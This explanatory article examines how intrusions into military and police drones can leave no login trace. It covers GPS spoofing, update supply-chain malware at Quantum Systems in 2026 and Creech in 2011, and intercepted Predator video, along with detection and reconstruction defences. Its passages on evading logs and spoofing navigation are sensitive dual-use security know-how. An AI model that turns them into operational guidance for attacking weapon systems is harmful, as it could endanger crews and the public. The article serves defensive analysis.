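# Undetected intrusion into military and police unmanned systems

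## How an unmanned weapon can be interfered with and show no login

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or robot with no crew aboard, steered remotely by a person or by its own software. Armed forces use these machines for reconnaissance and strikes. Police forces use them mainly as flying cameras, and some also have ground robots. An intrusion is any unauthorised act that takes over the machine, misleads it, alters its software or copies the data it collects. An investigator who suspects an intrusion on an office computer can start from the list of logins. An unmanned system also acts on radio messages, satellite navigation signals and sensor readings, much of which reaches it without anyone logging in. Even a complete and correct list of logins can therefore contain no sign of the intruder.

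### The parts of the system and the path of a command

NATO's standard STANAG 4586 is meant to let one member state's control equipment operate another's aircraft. Its third edition divides an unmanned aircraft system into five elements. The air vehicle consists of the airframe, the engine and the flight electronics. The payload is what the aircraft carries for its task, which can be sensors and their recorders, weapons with their control mechanisms, or both. A data link connects a terminal in the aircraft with one on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft. People use the control system, which most writers call the ground control station, to plan the mission, load it into the aircraft and run it. The last element launches and recovers the aircraft. *Lesson 2* of a Penn State course on drones also counts the people as an element, including the soldiers who support an armed version.

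Small drones like those police forces fly use cheaper versions of much the same parts. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote controller or ground control station, a radio link at 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz (sometimes a mobile phone network instead), a flight computer, a GPS receiver and a camera.

*What is an uncrewed aircraft and how does it actually fly*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that an operator may order the aircraft to hold an altitude or follow a route and leave the small corrections to the electronics on board. The ground control station turns the order into a message, the data link carries it, and the flight computer works out what the motors and control surfaces must do. To do this, the flight computer needs the aircraft's position. Most small aircraft navigate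 by GPS alone, according to Sharifi and colleagues, so a false position can turn the aircraft just as a false command can.

In a crewed aircraft, wires run from the cockpit to the electronics that hold and release the weapons. In an unmanned aircraft, a data link replaces those wires. A patent published by the European Patent Office notes that such a link may be complex and costly to analyse, and calls for independent interlocks, which block a release until a separate condition holds. *Store Management System And Method Of Operating The Same*, a US patent application on the website USPTO.report, describes a system in which the crew's station sends a series of master-arm messages at a fixed interval and the aircraft reports its arm status back. Two further "critical control messages" must reach the aircraft before it changes from one state to another. Both documents describe designs, and neither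 is evidence of how any weapon in service works.

### What each part records

An event log is a computer's record of logins, commands, changes and faults. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (Mantas and Patsakis, 2021) examines what each part of a drone system stores, from an investigator's point of view. The inventory below comes largely from that paper.

| Part | What it usually records | Who can read it |
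|---|---|---|
| Ground control station | Planned routes and most of the flight data; logins and commands, if the owner has switched such logging on | The unit that runs it, or an investigator who obtains the device |
| Radio or satellite link | Nothing lasting, unless someone captures the traffic | Whoever made the capture, if they can decrypt it |
| Flight computer | Position, altitude, battery and signal data, errors | On open designs, anyone with the memory card; on closed ones, often only the manufacturer |
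| Companion computer (a second onboard computer for tasks such as avoiding obstacles) | Mission scripts it ran, data it sent | Anyone with access to its storage |
| Cameras and other sensors | Pictures, video, measurements | Whoever holds the card or the device |
| Weapon release electronics | Arm status, at least as a message to the crew | The armed force and its suppliers |
| Remote servers | Copies of flight logs and images | The manufacturer and its customer |

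Drones differ in how much useful flight data they store and how easily investigators can read it. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) examined a drone with a Pixhawk, a common flight computer that writes sensor readings, vehicle status and control inputs to a microSD card. Ordinary ground control software makes this data readable. The Chinese manufacturer DJI stored the flight data of its Phantom III in an encrypted, proprietary file, and researchers had to write a tool to open it. Mantas and Patsakis point out that the simplest radio-controlled aircraft store nothing useful to an investigator.

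A login record is an entry in an event log that gives the account name, the machine, the time, and whether authentication succeeded. Authentication is the check that a person, device or message is what it claims to be. A successful entry proves that somebody presented the right password, card or key, but not who sat at the controls afterwards. For example, an armed MQ-9A Reaper lost its engine on 31 August 2025 while the pilot was on a restroom break and a colleague had taken the seat, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. Unless pilots log in again at every such change, the login record will name the wrong pilot.

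Suppose a pilot orders an aircraft to climb from 1,000 to 1,500 metres. The ground control station should already have logged the pilot's login, and it should now log the command, the time and the account. The flight computer should then record the new target altitude, followed by more engine power and a rising altitude. The aircraft sends its status back over the link, and the station stores that too. An investigator can compare the two logs. If the flight log shows a climb with no matching command in the station's log, the cause may be a fault, a decision by the aircraft's own software or a command from somebody else. The comparison works only if the clocks agree. To keep them in agreement, STANAG 4586 has the control system set the clock of the software that translates its messages for each type of aircraft, to within ten milliseconds.

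Control can also transfer by design, without a login. The U.S. Air Force found that in an August 2023 MQ-9 accident, automatic software had already lifted the aircraft off the runway when the radio uplink returned. Control passed immediately to the pilot's console, where the throttle was still at ground idle, and the aircraft stalled four seconds later. An investigator who expected a login at every change of control would have suspected an intruder.

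### Five reasons for a missing login

An intrusion may leave no foreign login in the records for any of five reasons.

1. No login took place. False satellite navigation signals could draw an aircraft off its route while the station's list of logins stayed exactly as the crew left it.
2. The system did not record logins. If the owner of a ground control station had switched this kind of logging off, an intruder could sign in and leave no entry.
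3. The intruder used valid credentials. Someone with a pilot's stolen password would add one more ordinary entry under the pilot's name.
4. Someone altered the record. An intruder with an administrator's rights could delete the entries for the twenty minutes that mattered.
5. The record existed but nobody read it. A station might store an alarm about an unknown account in a file that no one opened until the aircraft had crashed.

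Better access logging helps only when logins went unrecorded. An intruder with stolen credentials does leave a login, but it appears under a valid account, so the only clue is what the user did next. An owner can guard against altered logs by keeping a copy elsewhere or using a tamper-evident log, in which later changes can be discovered. Unread alarms are a problem of staffing and attention.

Intrusions without a login take many forms, and people used to office computers find them the hardest to keep in mind. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) repeats a list from earlier work of six kinds of cyberattack on drones: jamming the channel, intercepting messages, deleting them, injecting them, faking them, and attacking the system on board. Only the last need involve a computer with user accounts. Civilian GPS signals are not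 encrypted, as Sharifi and colleagues note, so a receiver can mistake a false signal for a real one. Jamming can move an aircraft without any command, since many small drones hover, fly home or land when they lose the link. Mantas and Patsakis add backdoors in firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware directly. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour or way in that stays inactive until a particular input or key arrives. If a supplier's product contains one, the intruder may have finished the work before the police or the army took delivery.

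### Three ways to detect an intrusion

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer, network or machine and raises an alarm at signs of unauthorised activity. The oldest approach compares activity with a list of signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. Its alarms are precise, but it misses any attack that is not on the list. *A Survey of Security in UAVs and FANETs* (2023) notes that the list needs regular updates. These are hard to deliver to a machine that spends weeks away from a network.

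Anomaly detection reports departures from a profile of normal behaviour, which software often learns from past data. *Deep transfer learning for intrusion detection in industrial control networks* (2023) rates this method better than signatures at finding new threats. The method's weakness is that unusual activity often has an innocent cause, such as a new route, a gusty day or a replacement pilot. Khanfor and colleagues recommend cautious alarm thresholds for drones on patrol because the aircraft's own movement can set off false alarms.

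In specification-based detection, an expert writes rules for what the system may do, and the detector reports any breach. *Intrusion Detection Systems for Networked Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) describes such rules as following from the aircraft's expected behaviour. For example, a rule might forbid the weapon from changing to armed unless the station has first sent an arm message. Such a rule can catch a previously unseen attack, provided the attack breaks it. Writing the rules takes expert labour, and the detector misses attacks that only a forgotten rule would have caught.

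A signature detector misses a login with a stolen password, because entering a correct password matches no known attack. An anomaly detector may flag the login if it happens at three in the morning on a console the account's owner has never used. A specification detector flags it only if it breaks a written rule, such as one that bars a pilot from having two sessions open at once.

A detector's location matters as much as its method. Khanfor and colleagues distinguish detectors on board, on nearby computers and at the ground control station. An onboard detector has little computing power, memory or energy available, but it can compare the satellite position with the motion sensors. A detector at the station can compare many aircraft. The US standards institute NIST wrote its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) for organisations' information systems. The four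 classes of product in a NIST (2007) bulletin about the guide monitor networks, wireless traffic, patterns of network use and individual computers. None monitors how a machine moves. *A systematic literature review on Security of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems* (2022) notes that a detector that does monitor movement misses any intrusion that leaves the flight pattern unchanged. Someone copying the video, for instance, does not need to disturb the flight.

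Alarms also take up the crew's attention. A detector that checks an aircraft once a second, with a false alarm rate (the share of harmless events it wrongly reports) of one per cent, would raise 684 false alarms in a 19-hour flight. That is an average of one every hundred seconds, and a crew that receives them that often will stop reading them.

### Preventing, detecting and reconstructing

Encryption, message authentication and interlocks are meant to prevent intrusions. If they fail, detection is meant to alert the crew while they can still disable the command link or keep the weapon safe. Reconstruction after the event cannot call back a weapon, but it can use whatever records survive to establish what happened and protect the next aircraft.

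The August 2025 Reaper incident shows that a reconstruction can achieve a lot, but slowly. After the forced landing, personnel removed sensitive equipment and demolished the wreck, so nobody examined the engine. The data logs survived, and the Air Force sent them to General Atomics, the manufacturer. The logs recorded a jump in fuel flow from 163 to 280 pounds an hour just as the engine lost power. General Atomics reproduced the pattern in a laboratory by suddenly closing the fuel shutoff valve.

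Normally that valve closes when the ground control station orders the engine to stop. The investigators concluded that it had closed without a command this time. The logs also recorded a sensor failure in the same fuel control unit, and the engine company Honeywell had once seen a wire in such a unit short and spark. A chafed wire was therefore the likely cause, and the board reported no sign of enemy action. Its president signed the report on 6 August 2026, more than eleven months after the loss. Login records would not have helped the investigators, because the evidence was in the fuel flow, engine speed and fault codes. People searching for intruders also have to consider that a fault can make a machine do something nobody ordered.

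### Why an empty record proves little

How much an empty record should reassure anyone depends on a comparison of two probabilities: the chance of finding nothing if an intrusion happened, and the chance of finding nothing if none did. Bayes' rule puts it as

odds of intrusion after the search = odds before × P(nothing found | intrusion) ÷ P(nothing found | no intrusion).

In an invented example, an investigator puts the chance of an intrusion at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, before checking the logs. The logs would reveal 40 per cent of intrusions, so they would be empty after the other 60 per cent. Without an intrusion, they would be empty 98 per cent of the time and show a false alarm 2 per cent of the time. Finding them empty therefore multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61, which lowers the chance of an intrusion only from 10 to about 6.4 per cent. If the logs revealed 99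 per cent of intrusions, finding them empty would lower the chance to about 0.1 per cent. If the suspected intrusion involves false navigation signals, the login record is equally likely to be empty whether or not the intrusion happened, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10 per cent.

A second source of evidence helps if it fails independently of the first. Two independent logs, each as good as the 40 per cent one, would lower the chance to about 4 per cent. They would lower it less if one administrator's account could alter both.

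The public history of these intrusions also calls for caution, because a short list of known cases could mean either that intrusions are rare or that they are common and secret. Information about weapon systems is highly secret, as Olejnik observes in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, and armed forces rarely disclose the weaknesses they find. One exception Olejnik cites is a report by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. It describes possible failed attempts to attack important weapons by "malicious insertion", meaning the planting of parts or code in the system. Nobody has publicly confirmed these attempts.

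## Malicious software in drone control stations: Quantum Systems in 2026 and Creech Air Force Base in 2011

Quantum Systems, a company in Gilching near Munich, makes reconnaissance and interceptor drones. Its customers include the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) and Ukraine. In late October 2026, the company discovered intruders in its network. According to press reports, the intruders had placed a malicious file on the server that distributes updates for QBase, the company's ground control software. If so, this was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through a supplier's product or update. In 2011, the U.S. Air Force found malicious software on ground equipment for its Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Portable hard drives had probably carried it in. Nobody has reported that an outsider logged in to a control station in either case.

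### The intrusion at Quantum Systems

The Bundeswehr grounded its whole fleet of the company's drones in October, before the public knew anything, according to a report by the magazine Der Spiegel cited in Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026). The company dates its discovery to the end of that month, so the grounding must have followed within days.

On the evening of Thursday 12 November, Quantum Systems said in a statement on its website that an internal investigation had found an active attack by "hostile actors". It said that its staff had contained the threat with the authorities, and that operating its unmanned systems posed no risk to users. InternetUA's *Виробник дронів для України Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Der Spiegel and the Financial Times published their accounts the same day.

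On 13 November the company told Reuters that the German drones were flying again and that the Bundeswehr had been the only customer to suspend flights (Antipov, 2026, *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*). The exact date flights resumed is not public. Also on 13 November, a spokesman for the chief public prosecutor's office in Bamberg confirmed a criminal investigation against persons unknown, according to Antenne Bayern's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum*. On 19 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update*, described the malware as planted in QBase updates used by Ukraine and the Bundeswehr. That wording could suggest that Ukrainian stations were infected too, but four days earlier Antipov had found no reports of infected ground stations outside Germany.

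The company confirmed that it was attacked, roughly when it discovered the attack, that it contained it and that flights resumed, which is much less than the headlines suggest. It did not disclose what the attackers were after, how they got in or what their software could do. The claim that the update server was involved comes from Der Spiegel, the Financial Times and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which may have relied on the same few people, so their reports may not be independent. At least one source "familiar with the situation" told the Financial Times that customers had received a warning about an infected file from the QBase update server. *FT* (Карымова, 2026), a report on the website of the Russian state broadcaster, relays this account. This part of the story is fairly credible because a warning sent to several armed forces would be hard to invent.

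According to the same press accounts, the fake update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers. Geekweek Interia's *Cyberatak na producenta dronów. Używają je Niemcy i Ukraina* describes those servers, not the drones, as the target. Antipov adds that nobody has confirmed an infection on board an aircraft. It is also unknown how many recipients installed the file or whether the attackers established themselves in any customer's network. Some reports date the attack to late October, but others give that as the date of its discovery, so the intruders may have gained access earlier.

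Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. German media report that the country's military counterintelligence service, domestic intelligence service and federal office for information security are investigating. Antenne Bayern notes that no one had publicly blamed Russia. Russia has an obvious motive, since Quantum Systems supplies Ukraine and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had announced in early October that Kyiv would get thousands more of the company's interceptors, but a motive is weak evidence.

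### Why an update needs no login

A person logging in has to request access, but the customer's computer usually fetches updates itself. It contacts the supplier's server, downloads a file and runs it. The program that does this normally has a system account with the right to install software, so nobody has to approve each change. The event log will then accurately record, for example, that the station installed a new version of its control software at 02:10. If the station has no internet connection, a technician may carry the file over on a drive, and the log will show the technician's own valid login, so in either case the customer's records will show no outsider.

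The intruders needed access to the supplier's network. Quantum Systems' logs may contain traces of that access, perhaps under a stolen account, but a customer cannot search them.

Once installed, malicious code has at least the same access rights as the program that carries it. According to Antipov, QBase users plan missions, control flights and process the collected data with the software. German crews use it for the Vector reconnaissance drone, which they call the Falke. Code inside such a program could copy routes and pictures, or change a plan before the crew loads it into the aircraft, without needing another login. There is no report that the October file did any of this.

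Antipov writes that the update's irregular distribution aroused suspicion and led to the protective measures, without explaining what was irregular. The file may have matched no announced release or arrived outside the usual schedule. Someone could notice either problem with the delivery without knowing anything about the malicious code. This kind of detection depends on the intruder being careless or in a hurry. An attacker who waited for the next planned release and altered it would have produced nothing irregular to notice.

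### Code signing

Code signing is the usual protection against false updates. It uses two mathematically linked keys: a private key that the supplier keeps secret and a public key that every customer can have.

1. The supplier finishes an update and computes its hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the file. With the common SHA-256 method the hash has 256 bits, and changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different hash.
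2. The supplier uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends out the file with the signature attached.
3. The customer's computer computes the hash of the file it has received.
4. It uses the public key to check whether the signature belongs to that hash. If it does not, the computer refuses to install the file.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the supplier meant to sign them or that the program is harmless.

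The method works well against impostors. 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) mentions a group called GhostShell, which has posed as a maker of interceptor drones since February 2026 to get into Ukrainian defence networks. A false update from such a group would fail the check because the group does not have the real manufacturer's key.

Signing also helps if intruders control only the update server, provided that the private key is kept elsewhere and every customer's computer checks signatures. The intruders can still offer an old, correctly signed version with a known weakness, so the computer should also refuse to install a lower version number. Quantum Systems has published no technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the false QBase update carried a valid signature. This matters to other customers because a valid signature would mean that the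 intruders had reached the company's key or the machines that build its software, while an invalid one would mean that some computers had failed to check.

The second of these happened to the American company SolarWinds in 2020. Intruders altered its network management software while the company's own machines were compiling it (turning source code into a runnable program). SolarWinds then signed the altered software with its genuine signature and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The security company FireEye discovered the intrusion months later, after it noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account. This trace came from the intruders' later use of an account, since the update itself had left no foreign login at FireEye.

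A supplier can make the theft of a key less damaging by requiring several keys. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) proposes this, along with separate keys for separate tasks. Suppose that each of three keys has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, independently of the others, and that an update needs any two of them. The chance that a thief can sign is then

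3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 per cent instead of 5. The gain disappears if all three keys are on the same network. It also does nothing against a SolarWinds-style attack, because three honest employees would all sign the altered program.

A supplier that learns of a theft can revoke the key so that customers' computers stop trusting it. Stations in the field may not receive the revocation for weeks. Revocation can also make them reject the supplier's genuine software, unless a trusted timestamp shows that the supplier signed it before the theft.

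### Reproducible builds

Compiling the same source code twice normally gives two slightly different files, because the output can depend on details such as the time, the folder name and the order in which the compiler reads the files. A customer who compares the supplier's program with a freshly compiled one will therefore normally find differences even if nobody has tampered with it.

To make a build reproducible, the supplier first removes these variations and specifies the exact source code, compiler and settings. A second party then compiles the program on its own machines and computes its hash. If the two hashes match, the supplier's program almost certainly comes from that source code. If they differ, nobody should install the program until someone has found out why.

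The comparison would have exposed the altered SolarWinds program, since a clean machine would have produced a different one. It also helps after the theft of a signing key, because a thief who can sign a malicious program still cannot make an independent builder produce the same hash. This protects a control station only if the station installs nothing without both the supplier's signature and a matching hash from the second builder.

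Military suppliers rarely publish their source code, so the second builder would have to be a government laboratory or another body that the supplier trusts with it. A rebuild cannot help if the intruder has changed the source code, because both builders will compile the same malicious version. The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a tampered compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Two builders who use the same tampered compiler will both get the backdoor. Using different compilers as a cross-check reduces that danger. Recompiling also does not reveal hidden behaviour that a recognition model has acquired in training.

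### Remote attestation

Signing and rebuilding apply to a file before it is installed. Remote attestation lets one computer check what software another has started. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), from the internet standards body IETF, describes the general scheme, in which one machine supplies evidence about itself and a verifier compares that evidence with approved values. With a security chip in the control station, a typical check runs as follows.

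1. When the station starts, a small piece of protected code computes the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it.
2. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds: new value = H(old value, hash of the program), where H is the hash function. Software can add to the chain but cannot set the value directly, so a malicious program that starts later cannot erase the entry for itself.
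3. The verifier sends the station a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs this number and its current value with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents a station from replaying an answer it gave last month, when it was still clean.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with those of approved software. It can refuse an unknown station the keys for the data link.

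Attestation could have shown how many Quantum Systems customers installed the file, which is one of the open questions about the case. Suppose an armed force has 40 control stations. If 37 report the approved value, two report a value that includes the false update and one does not respond, the force knows which two to take apart and which one to locate. Stored reports would also show which stations had run the file in the past.

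The list of approved values is the weak point because it often comes from the supplier. If intruders have altered the build, the supplier will list the malicious program as approved and every infected station will pass. Taking the values from an independent rebuild avoids this. This kind of attestation also measures programs when they start, so it can miss code added to a program that is already running.

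| What the intruder controls | Code signing | Reproducible build | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update server only | Blocks the false file, if stations check signatures | Exposes it | Shows which stations run it |
| Signing key | Fails | Exposes the false file | Shows it, unless the intruder can also change the approved values |
| Build machines | Fails, since the supplier signs the altered program | Exposes the alteration | Shows it only if the approved values come from elsewhere |
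| Source code | Fails | Fails | Finds affected stations only after someone has recognised the bad version |

### The malware at Creech in 2011

The crews at Creech flew Predators and Reapers over Afghanistan and other countries by satellite link. On 7 October 2011, *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet*, by Noah Shachtman in the magazine Wired, reported that a keylogger, a program that records everything a user types, had infected the "cockpits" from which pilots flew the aircraft. According to three sources with knowledge of the infection, it had reached both classified and unclassified machines, but missions continued. The sources did not know whether someone had targeted the base or the program had got there by accident, and Wired found no confirmed loss of classified information.

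The Air Force replied five days later with a different account. It said the program was a credential stealer, which collects user names and passwords, and not a keylogger. It described the program as a common nuisance that was not designed to transmit data or video. The program had infected a stand-alone Windows support network, which was part of the ground system but separate from the flight controls, and the pilots had never lost control of an aircraft. An unnamed defence official told the Associated Press that criminals generally used such programs against people who gambled or played games online.

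In both versions, malicious software was on ground equipment for armed drones, and portable drives were involved. They differ on whether it reached the machines the pilots flew from, and nobody has published evidence that settles this. The Air Force knew its own network better than any journalist, but it also had a reason to play the matter down. Its reassurance about data transmission is only partly convincing. A program on a network without outside connections cannot send anything to its author directly, but stolen passwords could still leave on a portable drive. Nobody has reported that this happened.

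Wired reported that the Host-Based Security System, software that the US military had installed to monitor individual computers, had detected the infection nearly two weeks before the article. The Air Force said that its network defence unit, the 24th Air Force, had found the malware on portable drives and told Creech on 15 September. A second Wired article, published the same month as the first, contradicted this, citing sources who said that the base had not told the 24th Air Force and that the unit's officers first learned of the infection from Wired. Whichever account is right, the malware was easier to detect because it was already known.

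Technicians first tried to remove the program by following instructions from the website of the security company Kaspersky, but one of Wired's sources said, "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back." The technicians eventually erased the internal hard drives completely and rebuilt the machines from scratch. The public accounts do not establish why the program returned, but the most likely reason is the portable drives, since an infected drive would reinfect a cleaned computer. Crews needed those drives to load new maps and move mission videos between machines that had no network connection. The military had restricted such drives after a worm spread through its networks in 2008, but Creech had been an exception. After the infection, according to Wired, the Air Force ordered drone units at other bases to stop using them.

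### When to let a grounded fleet fly again

Crews at Creech kept flying with infected ground equipment, while the Bundeswehr stopped flying before anyone had shown that any station was infected. The German decision is compatible with the company's "no risk" statement because the two refer to different times. The Bundeswehr stopped in October, when it could not know how far the file had spread. The company made its statement on 12 November, after what it described as successful containment. A spokesman told reporters the same day that the fleet was operational.

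Even so, an investigation of about two weeks cannot establish that there is "no risk". The company had not found any remaining danger, but outsiders do not know how much of its customers' networks it could search. It also had a commercial interest in reporting no risk. Antenne Bayern puts the company's valuation at seven billion euros, and the Financial Times reported that the grounding had already kept it out of a military exercise.

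A grounding makes sense if the expected harm of flying exceeds the harm of staying on the ground. If p is the chance that a station is compromised in a dangerous way, L the harm in that case and G the harm from the grounding, the commander should ground the fleet when p > G ÷ L. In peacetime, a grounding may mean a missed exercise. If a compromised station could do 500 times as much harm, any chance above 0.2 per cent justifies a grounding. For a unit at the front, two weeks without reconnaissance can lead to deaths. If a compromised station could do only five times as much harm as that, the commander should keep flying unless the chance exceeds 20 per cent. According to the company, the Bundeswehr was the only customer to stop flying. The others may have judged the same evidence sensibly for their own situations.

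Before returning the fleet to service, the Bundeswehr would need to know how the intruders got in and confirm that this route is closed, since they could otherwise send another update. It would also need to know when they first got in, because backups made after that date cannot be relied on.

The next step is to find every computer that received the file and every one that installed it. The supplier's download records can help, but intruders on the update server could have altered them, so the customer should also search its own machines for the file's hash. It should check every machine, because a sample can miss an infection. If one of 100 stations is infected and technicians examine 30 at random, they will miss it 70 per cent of the time. If five are infected, they will still miss all five 16 per cent of the time.

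The experience at Creech suggests that technicians should rebuild an infected station from scratch instead of cleaning it, and check every drive that has been connected to it. They should also replace all passwords and keys stored on it. They should check the aircraft too, because the lack of a confirmed infection on board may only mean that nobody has looked. Technicians can read out the firmware and compare its hash with that of a copy that intruders in the supplier's network could not have changed. The supplier should build the new version of QBase on clean machines, and sign it with a new key if the intruders might have reached the old one. A government laboratory could rebuild it as a second check. During the first flights, crews could compare the commands in the station's log with those the aircraft recorded.

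The Bundeswehr may have done all of this by 13 November. The federal office for information security and the military counterintelligence service were both involved, so it did not have to rely on the supplier's word. But Jyllands-Posten's *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør* (2026) reports that the German defence ministry does not disclose information about the use or readiness of its weapon systems, for security reasons. Civilian users, such as surveyors who use a version of the software called QBase 3D with the company's Trinity Pro aircraft, are worse off. When Antipov wrote on 15 November, there was no public list of file hashes or other signs of infection that they could use to check their own computers.

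## Intercepted video and false navigation signals

At Quantum Systems and at Creech, malicious software had at least reached a computer. An outsider can also watch or misdirect a drone without accessing its software, by receiving the radio signals it sends or imitating those it receives.

### The Predator video in Iraq

In December 2008, American troops captured a Shiite militant in Iraq whose laptop contained video from US Predator drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. A year later, the Wall Street Journal made the discovery public. *Drone TV* (2009) quotes the newspaper's source: "There was evidence this was not a one-time deal". The drones sent their video to the ground unencrypted. American officials had known about this weakness since the Bosnia campaign in the 1990s but assumed that local opponents would not know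 how to exploit it.

A Predator sends the same signal no matter how many stations receive it, so neither the aircraft nor its ground control station can detect an interception. Even a perfect event log would not show one. The Americans found out only because they captured copies of the video. They might also have become suspicious if people under observation kept leaving just after the camera found them, but those people could have heard the engine.

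The technical details are less certain. Press reports named a $26 program for capturing satellite downloads, but Graham (2009), in *SkyGrabber Is For Porn, Not For Hacking Predator Drones*, wrote that the program could not intercept this video. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected to the word "hacking" because the militants had only received what the aircraft was broadcasting, though this still let them see where the Americans were looking.

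A senior defence official quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* knew of no evidence that militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them. The Pentagon said it had fixed the interception problem. AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) explains that encrypting the ten-year-old system meant upgrading several parts of the link between aircraft and ground. Encryption makes intercepted video unreadable, but outsiders can still record the signal and may be able to use it to locate the aircraft.

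### How a satellite receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal leaves it. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the receiver can turn the travel time into a distance. Its own cheap clock is slightly wrong, however, and the receiver has to work out that error too. For each satellite,

c × (arrival time on the receiver's clock − departure time) = distance to the satellite + c × clock error,

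where c is the speed of light. There are four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. Four satellites supply the four equations that the receiver needs, and any further satellites let it check whether they all agree.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Nothing in an ordinary civilian satellite navigation signal proves who sent it, and the signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can easily be stronger. *Hacking Drones* (Wesson and Humphreys, 2013) compares them to the light of a 50-watt bulb 22,000 kilometres away. If the false signals have the timing that real ones would have somewhere else, the equations the receiver uses to calculate its position still have a valid solution, but the position is wrong.

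Many receivers discard any satellite signal that is inconsistent with the others. Todd Humphreys, who directs the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, explained at a July 2012 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that this check works against a single faulty satellite but not against a spoofer that generates a whole set of consistent signals.

### The Texas demonstration of 2012

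Humphreys and his students had proposed in February 2012 that the Department of Homeland Security let them run a test on a real drone. The department was preparing navigation tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and it authorised the experiment on condition that the university provide the people, equipment and aircraft. "No one would lend us a drone," Humphreys said in an interview with Charette (*Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux*, 2012). The team bought a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter weighing about 10 pounds that police forces also used. *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Rees, 2012) reports that staff from Homeland Security and the Federal Aviation Administration watched the test.

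On 19 June the helicopter hovered automatically at 50 or 60 feet (the team's accounts differ). From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team sent false signals that made the helicopter appear to be climbing. The flight computer was set to hold a constant height, so it lowered the helicopter. About 10 feet above the ground, a safety pilot took manual control and prevented a crash.

The aircraft's altimeter measured height from air pressure, and its software ignored the height reported by GPS. But *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) explains that the software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the aircraft's next position. The false speed therefore raised the height estimate despite the altimeter. The altimeter did not protect the aircraft, because the software raised no alarm when the two sensors disagreed.

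In *Letter to the Editor*, published in GPS World, the navigation engineer James Farrell reports that, according to the manufacturer's chief scientist, a simple command from the control station would have made the aircraft ignore GPS vertical speed. Farrell concluded that the test conditions had not been entirely normal. Shepard and colleagues wrote that they had flown the helicopter as sold. Both statements can be true if there was a safer setting that the standard configuration did not use. More seriously, Rees reports that the manufacturer's mode for flying without GPS was off during the test. The experiment therefore proved that false signals can bring down a drone that relies on GPS, but not how well that mode would have protected it.

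Aviation Week's *Civil GPS Spoofing Tests Underline UAS Vulnerability* describes an operator "unaware control has been hijacked". That fits a real attack better than this test, in which the university supplied both the crew and the spoofer. The team's accounts do not describe the control screen, but an animation that Humphreys showed to Congress suggests what a crew might see. In it, a "ghost" aircraft at the drone's falsely calculated position heads correctly for its destination while the real one goes elsewhere. On a map that shows only the reported position, the drone would appear to be obeying. The event log would contain the crew's genuine login and order to hover. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, later found that a spoofed drone may fly far off its planned route without raising an alarm.

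Making a drone crash is much easier than steering it precisely, according to Shepard and colleagues, because to steer it precisely the attacker must constantly know its true position and have a good model of its autopilot. The drone industry's association pointed out at the hearing that the aircraft had been hovering near the ground with few safeguards, and that the university had needed four years to develop its software. Humphreys agreed that an ordinary person could not build such a device, but thought a major rival state could easily do so.

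### The RQ-170 in Iran

The team's interest in drones had begun with the loss of an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone. In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had captured the drone and showed it on television, apparently almost intact. Iranian officials said that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it and landed it. Shepard and colleagues quote a more detailed account that an Iranian engineer gave later. According to the engineer, Iran jammed the link to the American operators, which put the drone on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS coordinates that placed it close to its base in Afghanistan, so that it landed in Iran.

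The American government first said only that it had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. Officials later acknowledged that the aircraft belonged to the CIA, and President Obama asked for its return. Officials said they had no sign that hostile fire had brought it down, and retired Air Force general David Deptula attributed the landing to a problem with the aircraft. The United States has never published a full explanation.

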